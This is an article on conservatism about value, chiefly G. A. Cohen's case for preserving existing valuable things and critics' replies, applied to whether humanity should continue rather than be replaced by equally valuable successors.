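# Conservatism about value and the case for preserving humanity because it already exists

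## The difference between preserving a thing and preserving its value

Conservatism about value holds that there is reason to preserve existing valuable things beyond the reason to keep the amount of value in the world high. The name does not refer to party politics. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the view its best-known defence in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which described a bias towards keeping what is of value even when something more valuable could replace it. The philosophers Johann Frick and Samuel Scheffler have applied related ideas to the survival of humanity.

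For humanity, the view matters when we compare two futures. In the human future, people go on living for, say, another million years. In the successor future, humanity soon dies out and other beings take its place. They have friendships, music and science, their lives go as well as human lives would have gone, and they survive for just as long as humanity would have. Nobody dies early in the changeover, because the last humans have no children and live out comfortable lives. The total good minus the total bad is the same in both futures. The central question is whether anything favours the human future, and anyone who answers yes needs a reason other than the totals.

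The detail about the last generation ensures that the process of extinction harms no one in the successor future, which keeps that harm out of the comparison. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes this process, Going Extinct, with whatever suffering and early death it involves, from Being Extinct, the state afterwards. Derek Parfit's famous argument about the state afterwards doesn't apply either. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, since only the second war rules out all future people and all the value their lives would have had. In the successor future that value still comes about, in other lives. Parfit's argument may be a good one against extinction with nothing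 after it, but it gives no reason to choose one of these two futures over the other.

### Bearers of value and kinds of value

A bearer of value is the particular thing that is valuable: this painting, this person, this friendship. Its value is a property that another thing might have to the same degree. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, illustrates the distinction with Plato's *Symposium*, in which the character Diotima holds that all beautiful people share the same beauty. She concludes that we should love beauty itself and not the people who have it. A lover who accepted this would have no reason to regret exchanging a partner for an equally beautiful stranger. Cohen holds the opposite view, that we should care about the individual.

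Whether a swap leaves anything to regret depends partly on how the things swapped are valuable. Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. Money is the clearest example. Nebel imagines that you pick up a $10 bill that a stranger dropped on the footpath, and as you do, a $10 bill of your own flies out of your pocket and into the stranger's hands. Neither of you has any reason for regret, because each bill was valuable only for what it could buy, and you can both buy exactly what you could before.

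Final value, which some authors call noninstrumental value, is the value a thing has for its own sake. Philosophers long equated it with intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties, including how its parts fit together, and not on its relations to anything outside it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that the two differ, and their best-known example is a dress that belonged to Diana, Princess of Wales. Her admirers value the dress because it was hers, and an exact copy would lack that history. So the dress has final value that is not intrinsic, because it depends on whose dress it was.

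Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen grant that a wish to be close to someone they admire may be part of what causes people to value the dress, but they deny that this makes the valuing instrumental. They compare the dress with an untouched wilderness. We could still value the wilderness even if we could never visit it, so its value to us cannot lie in the contact it makes possible. Napoleon's hat and a gun from the battle of Verdun are similar examples. Rarity may matter too, since each of Napoleon's hats would probably be worth less if a great many had survived.

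The distinction between intrinsic and final value affects which things conservatism about value covers. Cohen used "intrinsic value" to mean the value a thing has in itself, independently of its consequences. Nebel points out that this wording blurs the distinction, and restates Cohen's view in terms of final value because there seems to be reason to preserve Diana's dress even if something equally valuable could replace it. The distinction is also relevant to the two futures. Successors might resemble human beings in every internal respect, including their bodies and ways of thinking, but they would still not be the beings who painted the caves at Lascaux. Whether such a history gives humanity any final value is a further question, but it could not arise under a theory that recognised only intrinsic value.

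### Promoting value and preserving what has it

Promoting value means bringing about more of it, or at least stopping the amount from falling. One always promotes a state of affairs, such as there being less pain in the world next year. Preserving something means keeping a particular thing in existence. The two often call for the same act, since a curator who saves a good painting from damp also keeps up the amount of beauty in the world. They call for different acts when letting the painting rot would free the money for a better one.

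Some philosophers think that talk of valuable things is only shorthand for talk of valuable states. W. D. Ross held that only facts can have ultimate value. On this approach, calling Diana's dress valuable for its own sake means that it is good that a dress with that history exists. The history is then part of the state, so the value is intrinsic after all. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this reverses the order of explanation. On their view, if it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable.

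They also ask whether the good state is the dress's existence or its continued existence given that it already exists. Perhaps nothing about its existence is good, but its loss would be bad, or would be bad if somebody destroyed it on purpose. People can believe that nobody should destroy the dress without believing that the world is better for having it. If the existence of a certain kind of thing is good, there is some reason to make more of them. Conservatism about value needs only the claim that such a thing should continue once it exists. That claim gives us reason to look after the ones we have but, so far, no reason to make any.

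The disagreement rests on a question about how to respond properly to value. If the only proper response is to want more of it and bring more about, then states are the natural candidates for having value, because people prefer and promote states. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen favour a pluralist account, drawing on the philosopher Marcia Baron, on which different values call for different responses. Some valuable things are worth producing in quantity, while the proper response to an untouched wilderness is to protect it, and the proper response to Diana's dress is to cherish it and keep it safe.

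Conservatism about value adds a pro tanto reason, meaning one that counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed. As Nebel explains, we can have reason to do a thing even when it is not the case that we ought to do it. A museum guard has a pro tanto reason to carry a Vermeer out of a burning gallery and a much stronger one to get the visitors out first. The guard who rightly leaves the painting behind still had a reason to save it. Conservatives about value can likewise accept many replacements while maintaining that there was a reason against each. The view may also be limited in scope. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) reconstructs a thesis from Cohen's work that concerns "some valuable things", which leaves open whether it applies to others.

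### Why counting value makes equal things interchangeable

Suppose a theory ranks outcomes only by how much value they contain. If an outcome contains the things a, b and c, and v(a) is the value of a, the total is v(a) + v(b) + v(c). Destroying a and replacing it with d changes the total by v(d) − v(a). If d is exactly as valuable as a, the two outcomes rank equally. If d is even slightly more valuable, the outcome with d ranks higher, and if the theory also requires us always to bring about the best outcome, we must make the swap. The fact that a already existed doesn't affect the ranking, because the total depends only on the value of each thing.

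Utilitarians must accept this result in some form. Ideal utilitarians such as G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall count other goods besides pleasure, such as beauty. Nebel observes that they seem committed to saying that morality can require us to destroy a beautiful work of art, or end a loving relationship, to make way for a somewhat better one. Classical utilitarians, who count only well-being, believe that morality can require us to end a person's worthwhile life to create a new life worth living.

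These conclusions can be softened in real cases, because a killing causes fear and grief, which lower the total, and the promised replacement may never appear. An ideal utilitarian can add that destroying a beautiful thing is vicious and that vice makes the world worse. Nebel doubts that the appeal to vice succeeds, because a person who destroys one statue to make room for a better one may be acting to promote the good, and it is hard to see why that motive should always count as a vice. These replies also concern only the side effects of a swap. Where the side effects cancel out, as they do by stipulation in the two futures, equal things are interchangeable again.

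Nebel traces the result to a picture of value as a physical quantity like mass, and finds this picture in Moore. Replacing a 3-gram object with another 3-gram object loses no mass. If goodness worked the same way, people and paintings would be containers for it, and replacing one with another that held as much would be no loss. Cohen complains that such views make the bearers of value "in a deep sense, dispensable" (quoted in Bader's 2013 review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*).

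Not every ranking of outcomes has this feature. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that we could in principle rank possible worlds partly by how long valuable things last. Such a ranking could put the human future ahead. The claim that the two futures contain the same total should therefore be read as applying before duration is given any weight.

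### Three outcomes called extinction

Torres writes that most people take human extinction to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. Many futurists use "humanity" more broadly, to include any successors we might have, even entirely nonbiological ones, though some require that the successors have a moral status comparable to ours. In this broader sense, our species could die out next century without human extinction occurring. Two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction when one wants to save the species and the other would be glad to see something better replace it.

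Three outcomes should be distinguished. In one, the last human dies and no comparable beings follow. Other life could still survive. Mogensen points out that a bioengineered pandemic that killed every human would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals.

Another is transformation, in which humanity becomes something very different through continuous steps. Evolution could do this given enough time, and people might do it faster by modifying themselves. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks such a change need not be a catastrophe and might even be very desirable, depending on what we changed into.

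The successor future is a replacement, meaning that humanity ends and distinct beings arrive whose existence is at least as valuable. Philosophers who discuss this possibility usually think of the successors as artificial minds, though the definition doesn't require them to be machines. Derek Shiller, for example, argued that humans should make way for artificial beings with better lives.

Some futures are hard to classify as either a transformation or a replacement of humanity. Mogensen describes one with no human organisms but billions of emulated minds running on computers, derived long ago from scans of human beings, with psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. Finneron-Burns considers such minds together with artificial intelligence that becomes conscious without having been copied from anyone. The arrival of the uncopied minds would be a replacement. The emulations inherit human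 memories and skills but not biological bodies, and one could describe their arrival as either, depending on what one thinks humanity is.

If only the amount of value matters, the loss depends on how much good comes afterwards, so an end with nothing after it may be a vast loss, while a transformation or a replacement may be no loss at all. Conservatives about value also care whether the thing that had the value still exists. It does not survive being replaced, however well its successors do. Whether it survives a transformation depends on how much a thing can change and still be the same thing.

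The reason to create happy lives gets stronger as the number of lives grows, and it is equally strong whether humans or successors will live them. The conservative reason is to keep humanity going because humanity already exists and is valuable. It does not by itself favour a larger population, and creating happy successors, however many, would not fulfil it.

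## Cohen's argument for keeping existing valuable things

Cohen was a socialist who worked at All Souls, an Oxford college of research fellows. Michael Otsuka, who edited Cohen's papers after his death in 2009, recounts in the *Editor’s Preface* to *Finding Oneself in the Other* that a proposal for the college to accept money from outside sources prompted Cohen to set out the case for conservatism.

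A draft of Cohen's "A Truth in Conservatism" was in circulation by November 2007. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, recommended the draft but disputed Cohen's reason for not saying how far we should act on the truth he had found when it conflicts with other truths. Cohen wrote that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about the proportions. Harry replied that the relative weight of two values is also a philosophical question, and that people need an answer to it when they decide what to do. In a comment under the post, the philosopher Tom Hurka suggested that Cohen might be right about a weaker claim, that philosophers compare values in general terms but seldom attempt exact comparisons.

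In March 2009 Cohen sent a finished version, now called "Rescuing Conservatism", to the editors of a volume in honour of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In it he replaced All Souls with a fictional liberal arts college, because others had persuaded him that critics would mock him for defending an elite institution he belonged to. Otsuka put All Souls back for the version in *Finding Oneself in the Other*. He says this decision was easier because he was preserving something valuable that might otherwise be lost.

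### All Souls and the three strands of the essay

Suppose the outside money would have made All Souls a somewhat better research college. Someone who cared only about the amount of value would have taken it. Cohen thought there was also a reason to refuse, because All Souls was already valuable. The college would have survived the change, but with a different character. His conservatism therefore covers keeping valuable things as they are as well as keeping them in existence, so it could apply to transforming humanity and not only to replacing it.

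Particular valuing is one of three ideas Cohen distinguishes within the conservative attitude. It means caring about a particular thing itself, such as a college or a painting, and not only the value it has. The thing's good qualities explain why it deserves that care.

Personal valuing depends on a thing's relation to the person who values it. Cohen had a favourite pencil eraser, though he did not think it especially valuable. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, observes that his attachment to it could give him a reason to keep it even if he could replace it with one that had a small, attractive picture on it. Nobody else has that reason. Particular valuing responds to a value that anyone could recognise, so a stranger who had never visited All Souls could still have some reason to want it to stay as it was.

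The remaining idea is accepting the given, which means taking some things as they come rather than trying to shape everything to our purposes. Cohen calls an attitude of mastery over everything repugnant and, at the limit, insane. One of his illustrations is a man who slowly replaces the parts of his body with artificial ones. Cohen thought the idea of accepting the given too deep to explore further in the essay, and later writers have developed it in different directions. McPherson uses the phrase "existential conservatism", the title of his paper, for an appreciative stance towards the world as it is, and treats this stance as the basis of particular and personal valuing. Quigley connects accepting the given with contentment. People who are ready at any moment to leave a spouse for someone slightly better will probably have less happy lives, even if they often succeed.

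The three ideas have different consequences for the choice between the human future and the successor future. Personal valuing gives human beings a reason to favour humanity, but it would give the successors a similar reason to favour themselves and an impartial observer no reason either way. Accepting the given counts most directly against redesigning ourselves. Particular valuing, if Cohen is right about it, gives even the impartial observer a reason to want humanity to continue. Most of his essay is about particular valuing, and most of the philosophers who have replied to him also concentrate on it.

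### The argument from cherishing

Cohen's argument for particular valuing begins with what it is to cherish something. A collector can say she will value a new painting until something better comes along, but she cannot decide to cherish it on those terms. She might correctly predict that her affection will lapse, but if she already plans to exchange the painting for any better one, she doesn't cherish it.

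Cohen then argues that a thing with final value is worthy of being cherished. Regarding it that way requires thinking there is reason to regret its destruction even if something equally good replaces it. People who care only about the total amount of value cannot think this, because on their view an equally good replacement leaves nothing to regret. So they fail to regard valuable things as those things deserve. Cohen concludes that we are right to be biased in favour of the valuable things that exist.

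Cohen imagines someone who happily destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to produce a slightly better one. He objects that this person treats the first statue as a mere vessel of aesthetic value. A collector who cheerfully gives up a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso makes the same mistake. Nebel supports the point by citing the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that when we respond to another person's value, we act for that person's sake and not just for the sake of the value.

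The step about people who care only about value is true almost by definition, and the step about regret is plausible given what cherishing involves. The claim that everything with final value is worthy of being cherished is easier to doubt. Cohen needs it to mean only that cherishing would be a fitting response to any valuable thing. It can't mean that each of us must cherish all of them, since there are far too many. An opponent can still object that cherishing makes sense only for someone with a personal attachment to the thing, in which case the collector's love of her Tintoretto gives nobody else a reason to keep it.

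The statue example may also be less clear than it looks. We could be reluctant to destroy the statue because we are biased towards whatever we already have, or because of the statue's history. Sass suggests in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that a consequentialist could count that history as a further source of the statue's value.

### Why Cohen exempts injustice

Cohen did not apply his conservatism to matters of justice. He called it small-c conservatism, and he remained firmly opposed to the British Conservative Party and the right in general, which he thought conserved injustice. This exemption fits his view that the reason to preserve a thing comes from its value, since an unjust distribution of wealth has no value of the relevant kind. Cohen was also a luck egalitarian, who thought inequalities unjust when they result from luck and not from people's choices,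 so he did not want to conserve much of the world as it was.

McPherson doubts that the two positions are compatible. He argues that our talents and starting points in life are part of the given, so someone who accepts the given should not try to cancel every effect of luck. He prefers a theory of justice on which everyone should have enough. Cohen has a fair answer, since he claimed only that we must accept some things as given.

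A harder case arises when something valuable depends on an injustice. One reader of the 2007 draft, commenting on Harry's post, found it strange that Cohen praised the independence of All Souls when the college's income came from rents. If that income was unjust, Cohen's exemption suggests that the college's value is no reason to leave the injustice in place, though it may be a reason to look for another way to fund the college.

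### The margin

The bias toward existing valuable things has limits even where justice isn't at stake. Cohen calls conservatism an expensive taste, because conservatives give up some value to keep things that have value. He doesn't think they should keep those things no matter how much value they give up.

Bader expresses this as a margin. Let v(x) be the value of an existing thing, v(y) the value of a possible replacement, and c the margin. The rule is to keep x unless y is better by more than c, or v(y) − v(x) > c. If c is 0, we should accept every improvement, however small, which is the view Cohen rejects.

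Suppose a town has a concert hall worth 100 units, and c is 15. The town could build a new hall worth 110, but only on the same site. The gain of 10 is less than c, so the town should keep the old hall. If the new hall would be worth 120, the gain of 20 exceeds c and the town should build it, though it would still have a reason to regret losing the old one.

Nobody knows how to measure the margin c, and Cohen did not try. When the replacement is exactly as valuable as the original, the gain is 0, which is less than any positive margin. The human future and the successor future are equally good by stipulation, so if the rule applies to humanity at all, it favours the human future however small c is. The size of c matters only if the successors' future would be better than ours.

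Bader points out that, under this rule, the outcome can depend on the order in which we do things. The town could replace its old hall with either of the new ones, and it ought to choose the one worth 120. Suppose it builds the one worth 110 by mistake. Replacing that hall with the better one would now gain only 10 units, so the town should keep it. Bader finds this strange, because in hindsight there no longer seems to be a mistake that anyone should correct. Conservatives about value can probably accept this. A couple, for example, may have had good reason to wait before having a child, but once the child exists they have no reason to want to exchange it for the one they would have had later.

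A more serious difficulty concerns what c measures. It might be extra value that a thing has because it exists. Bader thinks Cohen had something like this in mind, partly because Cohen wanted his view to be compatible with consequentialism, on which the rightness of an act depends on how good its outcome is. On this reading the old hall is worth 115, more than the 110 that the new hall is worth before it exists. Once the town builds the new hall, however, that hall exists too and is worth 125, so the town should then be glad of a swap it had good reason to refuse.

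Bader concludes that giving the bearer more value is the wrong way to show that it matters. He finds it more promising to say that existing valuable things have a status we should respect. The margin is then the strength of our reason against giving the thing up, and we do not add it to the total. This reading also fits the definition of conservatism about value better.

Bader also asks whether, if we should favour existing good things, we should be equally keen to get rid of existing bad ones. We might then have to replace something worth −10 with something worth −12, and keep making such exchanges until the situation was dreadful. Cohen does not discuss this problem. He could reply that we cherish a good thing as an individual, whereas we mind a pain because of how bad it is, so replacing it with a worse one is no improvement.

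The bias toward existing things can also cover future things, which Cohen thought we can respect or abuse as we can present ones. Bader takes the test to be whether a thing will exist whatever we choose. If successors were certain to arrive whatever humanity did, the bias would protect them as much as it protects us. But in the choice between the two futures, whether successors exist depends on what we choose, so the bias protects only humanity.

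### Nebel's objections

Nebel calls Cohen's view existential conservatism because, on this view, we have a conservative reason to preserve anything that exists and has final value. He agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not just their value, but he doesn't see why this gives us a reason to preserve them.

Suppose you own one of Princess Diana's dresses, and you lose it in the process of acquiring another of her dresses that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. Nebel thinks it isn't obvious that you have more to regret than if both dresses had been merely useful. You could be content with the exchange without treating the dress as a container of value.

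Quigley discusses a similar example from Samuel Scheffler, about a painter called Jill who wants to paint new pictures. She isn't trying to maximise the amount of artistic value in the world, but she has no particular interest in preserving art either. Quigley adds that she might even destroy one of her own pictures to make another that she knows will be worse. Jill is interested in paintings rather than quantities of value, but she isn't a conservative. Cohen discussed a related case himself and saw that it was a serious problem.

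I think the best reply relies on both the distinction between value and its bearers and what caring about a particular thing involves. Before Jill starts a picture, there is no particular picture for her to care about. She wants there to be some new picture or other. But it is hard to see how someone could care about a friend for the friend's own sake and yet see no reason to prevent the friend's death. This reply works well for friends and children but less well for the dresses, since a person can apparently care about a dress and still be content to exchange it. Scheffler and Nebel each offer a different source for the reason to preserve things.

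Cohen could instead say that the reason is basic, with no further explanation. He would then have to rely on our reactions to cases, such as one the philosopher David O'Brien designed in *Conservatism Reconsidered*. The case compares two histories, each without beginning or end. In one, a valuable thing has always existed but is destroyed at a certain moment. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. It exists for an infinite time in both, but only one history includes its destruction. If we prefer the history without the destruction, and not for selfish reasons, we seem to have a conservative preference that the amount of value can't explain. Quigley accepts that the case isolates such a preference but doubts that it is strong enough to support Cohen's view. Cohen thought every sane person was conservative to some degree, but a person indifferent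 between these two histories would not seem insane.

### Sandcastles and pleasures

If we had reason to preserve anything that exists and has final value, we would have reason to preserve every beautiful sandcastle and pavement drawing for as long as possible. Nebel thinks we have no such reason, even if we could make them last for ever. Cohen says of bonfires and shooting stars that it is in their nature to change and disappear. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin similarly suggests that conversations and musical performances might be worse if they never ended. Nebel answers that if we let a thing go because keeping it would make it less valuable, we are again caring about its value more than about the thing. He also sees no reason to keep the sandcastle even if keeping it made no difference to its value.

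Cohen does better to appeal to the nature of the thing than to its value. Caring about a sandcastle as the particular thing it is includes accepting that the tide will wash it away, but we can accept that and still have a reason to stop somebody from kicking it over before then to make room for a slightly better one. The reason to preserve a thing is then a reason to let it last as long as something of its kind should. This answers the objection, but it requires an account of how long different things should last. Anyone who applies Cohen's view to humanity will have to explain why humanity should last a long time, like a cathedral, rather than a short time, like a sandcastle.

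Sensory pleasure is a harder case for conservatism. A pleasant sensation has final value, yet if you are enjoying one and could have a slightly better one instead, you should take the better one. Nebel sets aside pleasures that respond to something else of value. Parents who take pleasure in a child's achievements would not want that pleasure cut short for a greater pleasure in a good meal, but that is because of how they value the child. With purely sensory pleasures, the margin by which a replacement must be better seems to be 0.

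Cohen should narrow his thesis here. A pleasant sensation is good for the person who feels it, and that person is still there after the exchange and is better off. Nobody needs to cherish the sensation for its own sake. So final value isn't enough to make a thing worthy of being cherished, and the argument from cherishing has to begin with a narrower class of things. This makes the thesis less simple, but the narrower class can still include people and works of art. Showing that humanity has final value won't be enough to prove that it belongs to this class, so a separate argument is needed.

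### Things we could bring back

Nebel's last objection concerns valuable things that no longer exist. The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* is lost. Suppose we found a fake second book by the medieval philosopher Averroes, which had some value of its own, and could recover Aristotle's by destroying it. Nebel thinks we would have reason to do so. Existential conservatism gives us a reason to keep the fake, because it exists, but no reason to recover the original.

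He makes the same point with All Souls. In his example, the college takes the outside money, admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label, and immediately afterwards we get the chance to reverse these changes. Cohen would surely want to reverse them, but his principle gives us some reason to keep the college in its new form.

These examples are weaker than they look because, as Quigley points out, the originals in both are plausibly more valuable than their replacements, and conservatives can always accept a large enough improvement. If the old All Souls was worth 100 and the record label is worth 60, restoring the college gains 40 units, well above a margin of 15. The objection requires a case in which the record label is also worth 100. Restoring the college would then gain nothing, so under the rule we should keep the record label,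 but many people with conservative sympathies will still want the old college back.

Cohen accepted that his principle favours the newer thing in such a case, and he regarded this as a shortcoming. He suggested appealing to personal value. The fellows who loved the old college still love it just after it changes, and their attachment could give them a reason to restore it. Quigley develops this into his own theory, on which the reason fades as people lose their attachment to the old thing and become attached to the new one. That seems to describe the wish to restore things rather well. It also means that only those attached to the old thing have this reason to restore it. If humanity died out and successors replaced it, no humans would be left to have such a reason, and on this theory the successors would have a reason to bring humanity back only if they were attached to us.

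## Whether hidden value or bias explains the preference for existing things

Cohen relies on examples in which people are reluctant to swap a good thing for a slightly better one. Their reluctance supports a conservative reason to keep what already exists only if nothing else explains it equally well. The original may have value that the examples overlook, so that the swap would lose value overall. Or people may be biased towards whatever already exists, and would favour it even without a reason to.

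### Historical significance

Sass develops the idea that the original is worth more than it seems. The pen that Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may have final value because of that event, much as Diana's dress has final value because she owned it. A new pen could write better and still be worth less. Sass suggests that the traditions of All Souls College may likewise have final value because of their place in history, and that they may also keep up morale among the fellows. Someone who thinks we should always produce the most value can count both and decide that the traditions should stay.

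Counting like this also gives a rule for difficult cases. Suppose a historic building is a fire hazard and expensive to repair. Sass's consequentialist adds the building's final value, which comes from its history, beauty and rarity, to its instrumental value, such as the pleasure and knowledge tourists get from it. The owners should keep the building if the sum is greater than the value of a modern replacement, and replace it otherwise. Cohen offers no rule this definite, because he never says how large his margin is. Sass accepts that this may be a disadvantage of conservatism, but points out that the consequentialist's rule is easier to state than to apply, because we often have to judge a building's value by the same intuitions the rule was supposed to replace.

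The conservative can try to rule out hidden value as the explanation by counting it in the comparison. Suppose an old building, with its history and beauty fully counted, is worth as much as the convenient office block that would replace it. Many people will still think there is more reason to keep the old building. If they are right, there should still be more reason to keep it even if the office block were very slightly better.

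Sass doubts that this settles the matter. People may accept for the sake of argument that the buildings are equally valuable without believing it. When they judge that the old building should stay, they may just be judging that it is more valuable.

Chappell's blog post *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008) describes a more general form of this objection, raised at a workshop where Cohen discussed his view. One participant argued that if we reasonably prefer the existing thing, some feature of it must make the preference reasonable, such as its existence or its connection to our history. On a buck-passing account of value, for a thing to have value is for us to have reason to want it. On this account, any feature that gives us an extra reason to keep a thing also makes it more valuable, so every conservative reason reflects hidden value.

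Chappell suggested that Cohen could tie value more narrowly to the reasons anyone would have from an impersonal standpoint. We might then have other reasons, more particular or personal, to prefer the less valuable thing. This blocks the objection, but it doesn't suit Cohen very well if the remaining reasons are all personal, because he thought even a stranger to All Souls had some reason to want it to survive as it was.

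Another possible source of hidden value is existence itself. Sass discusses this suggestion, citing Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin's *Conservative Value* (2016), and finds it odd because philosophers don't usually regard existence as a property. Perhaps having existed for a while could add value instead. But a cinema doesn't become more valuable by having existed, apart from the enjoyment it provides, and neither does a state of happiness. If existing adds value to a cathedral but not to a cinema, something about cathedrals must explain the difference.

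History could matter a great deal in a real choice between humanity and successors, because humanity has a long past and newly arrived successors would have none. But it can't make the human future more valuable than the successor future here, because the two are stipulated to contain equal value, including any value that comes from history. Successors would also acquire their own history over a million years.

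### Regret without a bias

In his argument from cherishing, Cohen infers a bias in favour of existing things from our regret at losing them. In *Conservatism Reconsidered*, O'Brien argues that our judgements about Cohen's examples don't favour his thesis over standard views of value that have no conservative element.

Pluralism about value is one such view. If there are several basic kinds of value, gaining more of one doesn't restore what we lost of another. A Tintoretto and a Picasso are beautiful in different ways, so a collector who trades one for the other has something to regret even if the trade was an improvement. A commenter on Chappell's post used this point against Cohen, arguing that a collector who happily gives up the Tintoretto doesn't cherish it, but that people often give up things they cherish for something better, reluctantly and with great regret. On this diagnosis, Cohen's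 example supports his conclusion only because the collector gives up the painting happily.

Regret can make sense even when both losses would be of the same kind. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell imagines a consequentialist called Connie who has only enough anti-venom to save one of two poisoned people. Saving either would do the same amount of good. If Connie feels indifferent, as she might about receiving a $20 bill or two tens, she makes the moral mistake of treating the two people as interchangeable. She should feel torn, because there is a separate reason to save each person and the two reasons are equally strong.

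Chappell explains the mistake by distinguishing two versions of utilitarianism. In one, only everyone's total welfare has final value, and each person's welfare matters as a part of that total. In the other, which Chappell calls token-pluralistic utilitarianism, each person's welfare has final value separately. ("Token" here means a particular instance, as opposed to a type.) Under both versions, Connie should do whatever produces the most welfare, but they differ over what she should care about. A token-pluralist who accepts a small harm to one person to give a larger benefit to another still has reason to regret the harm, for the first person's sake. By contrast, someone who invests $5 and gets back $10 has nothing to regret, because each sum matters only as part of the investor's wealth.

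The same reasoning applies to art if particular artworks have final value. We should feel torn between a great painting and an equally great sculpture, but not between two equally good ways of saving the painting. A curator could therefore care about a Tintoretto for its own sake, regret losing it, and still exchange it for a slightly better Picasso. People can maximise value without caring only about the total, so the fact that regret is appropriate does not show that we should favour existing things.

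A life's plans and projects can also have hidden value. Chappell suggests that death is bad partly because it cuts them short, which would explain why we shouldn't kill one person to create a marginally happier one. This explanation is weaker in the successor future, where nobody dies early.

Cohen still needs a difference between losing a good thing and never having had it, which Chappell pointed out in the comments on the 2008 post. We can quite easily turn down a job that would have brought us more friends for one that pays better, but giving up a friend we already have for money is very different. Similarly, a collector choosing between the two paintings in advance might easily take the Picasso, and find it hard to part with the Tintoretto only after owning it. The paintings have the same kinds of value in both situations, so pluralism can't explain the difference.

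*Value Receptacles* narrows the gap by allowing us to regret unrealized possibilities as well. Suppose that either Bill or Max could have a happy child. If Bill's child would be happier, we could prefer that Bill's child be born and still regret the absence of Max's, whose life would have been valuable in its own right. Chappell accepts that we can regret this only for the sake of the world, not for the sake of Max's child, who doesn't exist. This is a difference in what we regret, but so far not in what we have most reason to do. Chappell leaves open whether we should benefit actual people in preference to creating happier new ones, and the choice between humanity and its successors depends on that question.

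### Stronger reasons to preserve than to create

Sass thinks the conservative should claim that our reason to preserve a thing can be stronger than our reason to create it or something else with all the same valuable features. Sass illustrates this with the following numbers, where x already exists and y could replace it.

| | Strength of the reason to create it | Strength of the reason to preserve it |
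|---|---|---|
| x | 90 | 98 |
| y | 95 | 95 |

If neither x nor y existed, we should create y, because the reason to create y has a strength of 95 and the reason to create x has a strength of 90. If x already exists and we can have y only by destroying it, we should keep x, because the reason to preserve x (98) is stronger than the reason to create y (95). Even so, y might be more valuable. If a thing's value matches the strength of the reason to create it, y is ahead by 5. If value matches the average of the reasons to create and to preserve it, y is ahead by 1, since the average is 95 for y and 94 for x.

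This also gives the conservative an answer to the buck-passing objection. An extra reason to preserve x need not make x more valuable than y if value also depends on our reasons to create things. A critic could insist that value depends only on our reasons to preserve things, which would make x more valuable. Sass finds that implausible, because people who want to maximise value are usually thinking about what to bring into existence.

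Sass compares a cathedral with a theme park to show that the numbers correspond to something real. A town could demolish its cathedral to build the park, which would provide jobs and give the children something to do. We may think the town should keep the cathedral. Suppose instead that there is no cathedral, and the town must choose between building one and building the park. The new cathedral would in time acquire the same historical significance that the old one has in the first version. Sass even imagines zoning rules that delay the park until the moment the new cathedral would acquire that significance. It seems reasonable for the town to choose the park in this version, even though it should keep a cathedral that already exists.

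The contrast is sharper with a war memorial. Demolishing one to build a theme park seems grossly disrespectful to the dead, but a town without a memorial might reasonably build the park and put up something smaller for the dead. Sass explains both cases by a duty of what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which means giving a thing the weight it is due when we decide what to do. Sass borrows from the philosopher Erich Hatala Matthes the idea that historically significant things put us in touch with a heritage. Destroying them can show disrespect for that heritage, while declining to add to it usually doesn't. Sass also offers an alternative explanation based on virtue, in which a good life includes a connection with one's heritage.

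Sass also finds the difference in how much we regret losing something when a similar but better thing replaces it. An executive who became very emotional about leaving an old office for one with slightly better lighting would seem odd, even if the old office had produced a great deal of wealth. But if a painter turns a good painting into a great one by painting over it, an art lover might reasonably cry over the loss of the good one. And if a town replaces a memorial to a small war with one to a much larger war, a sombre mood at the demolition seems appropriate.

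We may have reason to keep the memorial only because demolishing it would insult the dead. That reason would disappear if the memorial commemorated nobody. Sass's explanation therefore covers historically significant things, but not valuable things with no connection to anybody's past. The art lover's tears are also compatible with Chappell's view that we can regret a loss we were right to accept. The cathedral example is better evidence because it concerns what the town should do. But a consequentialist can reply that the demolition is itself a bad thing to do or to have happen. Testing that reply requires an example in which nobody demolishes anything.

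### The Mirrored Histories case

O'Brien's Mirrored Histories case comes close to this. It compares two endless histories in which a painting is the only thing of value. In Loss, the painting has always existed and ceases to exist at a moment t, while in Gain it begins to exist at t and lasts forever.

The two histories are mirror images around t, so someone who counts only how much value there is, and for how long, has no basis for preferring either. Pluralism doesn't provide one, since both histories contain exactly the same valuable thing. Historical significance doesn't explain a preference for Gain either. If age added value, Loss would be the better history, because the painting is already infinitely old at every moment it exists in Loss, while in Gain it is never more than finitely old.

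Conservatism can explain the preference if we state conservatism in terms of times. If a valuable thing exists at a time, we have reason to prefer that it continue to exist afterward, beyond the value that its continuing would add. In Loss, the painting doesn't continue to exist after t, but in Gain it continues after every time at which it exists. Quigley explains that one version of O'Brien's thesis applies to anything whose existence doesn't depend on what we choose. The painting meets this condition because it exists at some time in both histories.

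Several other explanations need to be excluded, including that the person comparing the histories might want to live alongside the only valuable thing in the universe. Quigley describes how O'Brien removes this motive by stipulating that the painting exists throughout the person's conscious life in both histories. In Gain it appears just before the person becomes conscious, and in Loss it disappears just after the person loses consciousness, so the choice makes no difference to what the person can see or enjoy.

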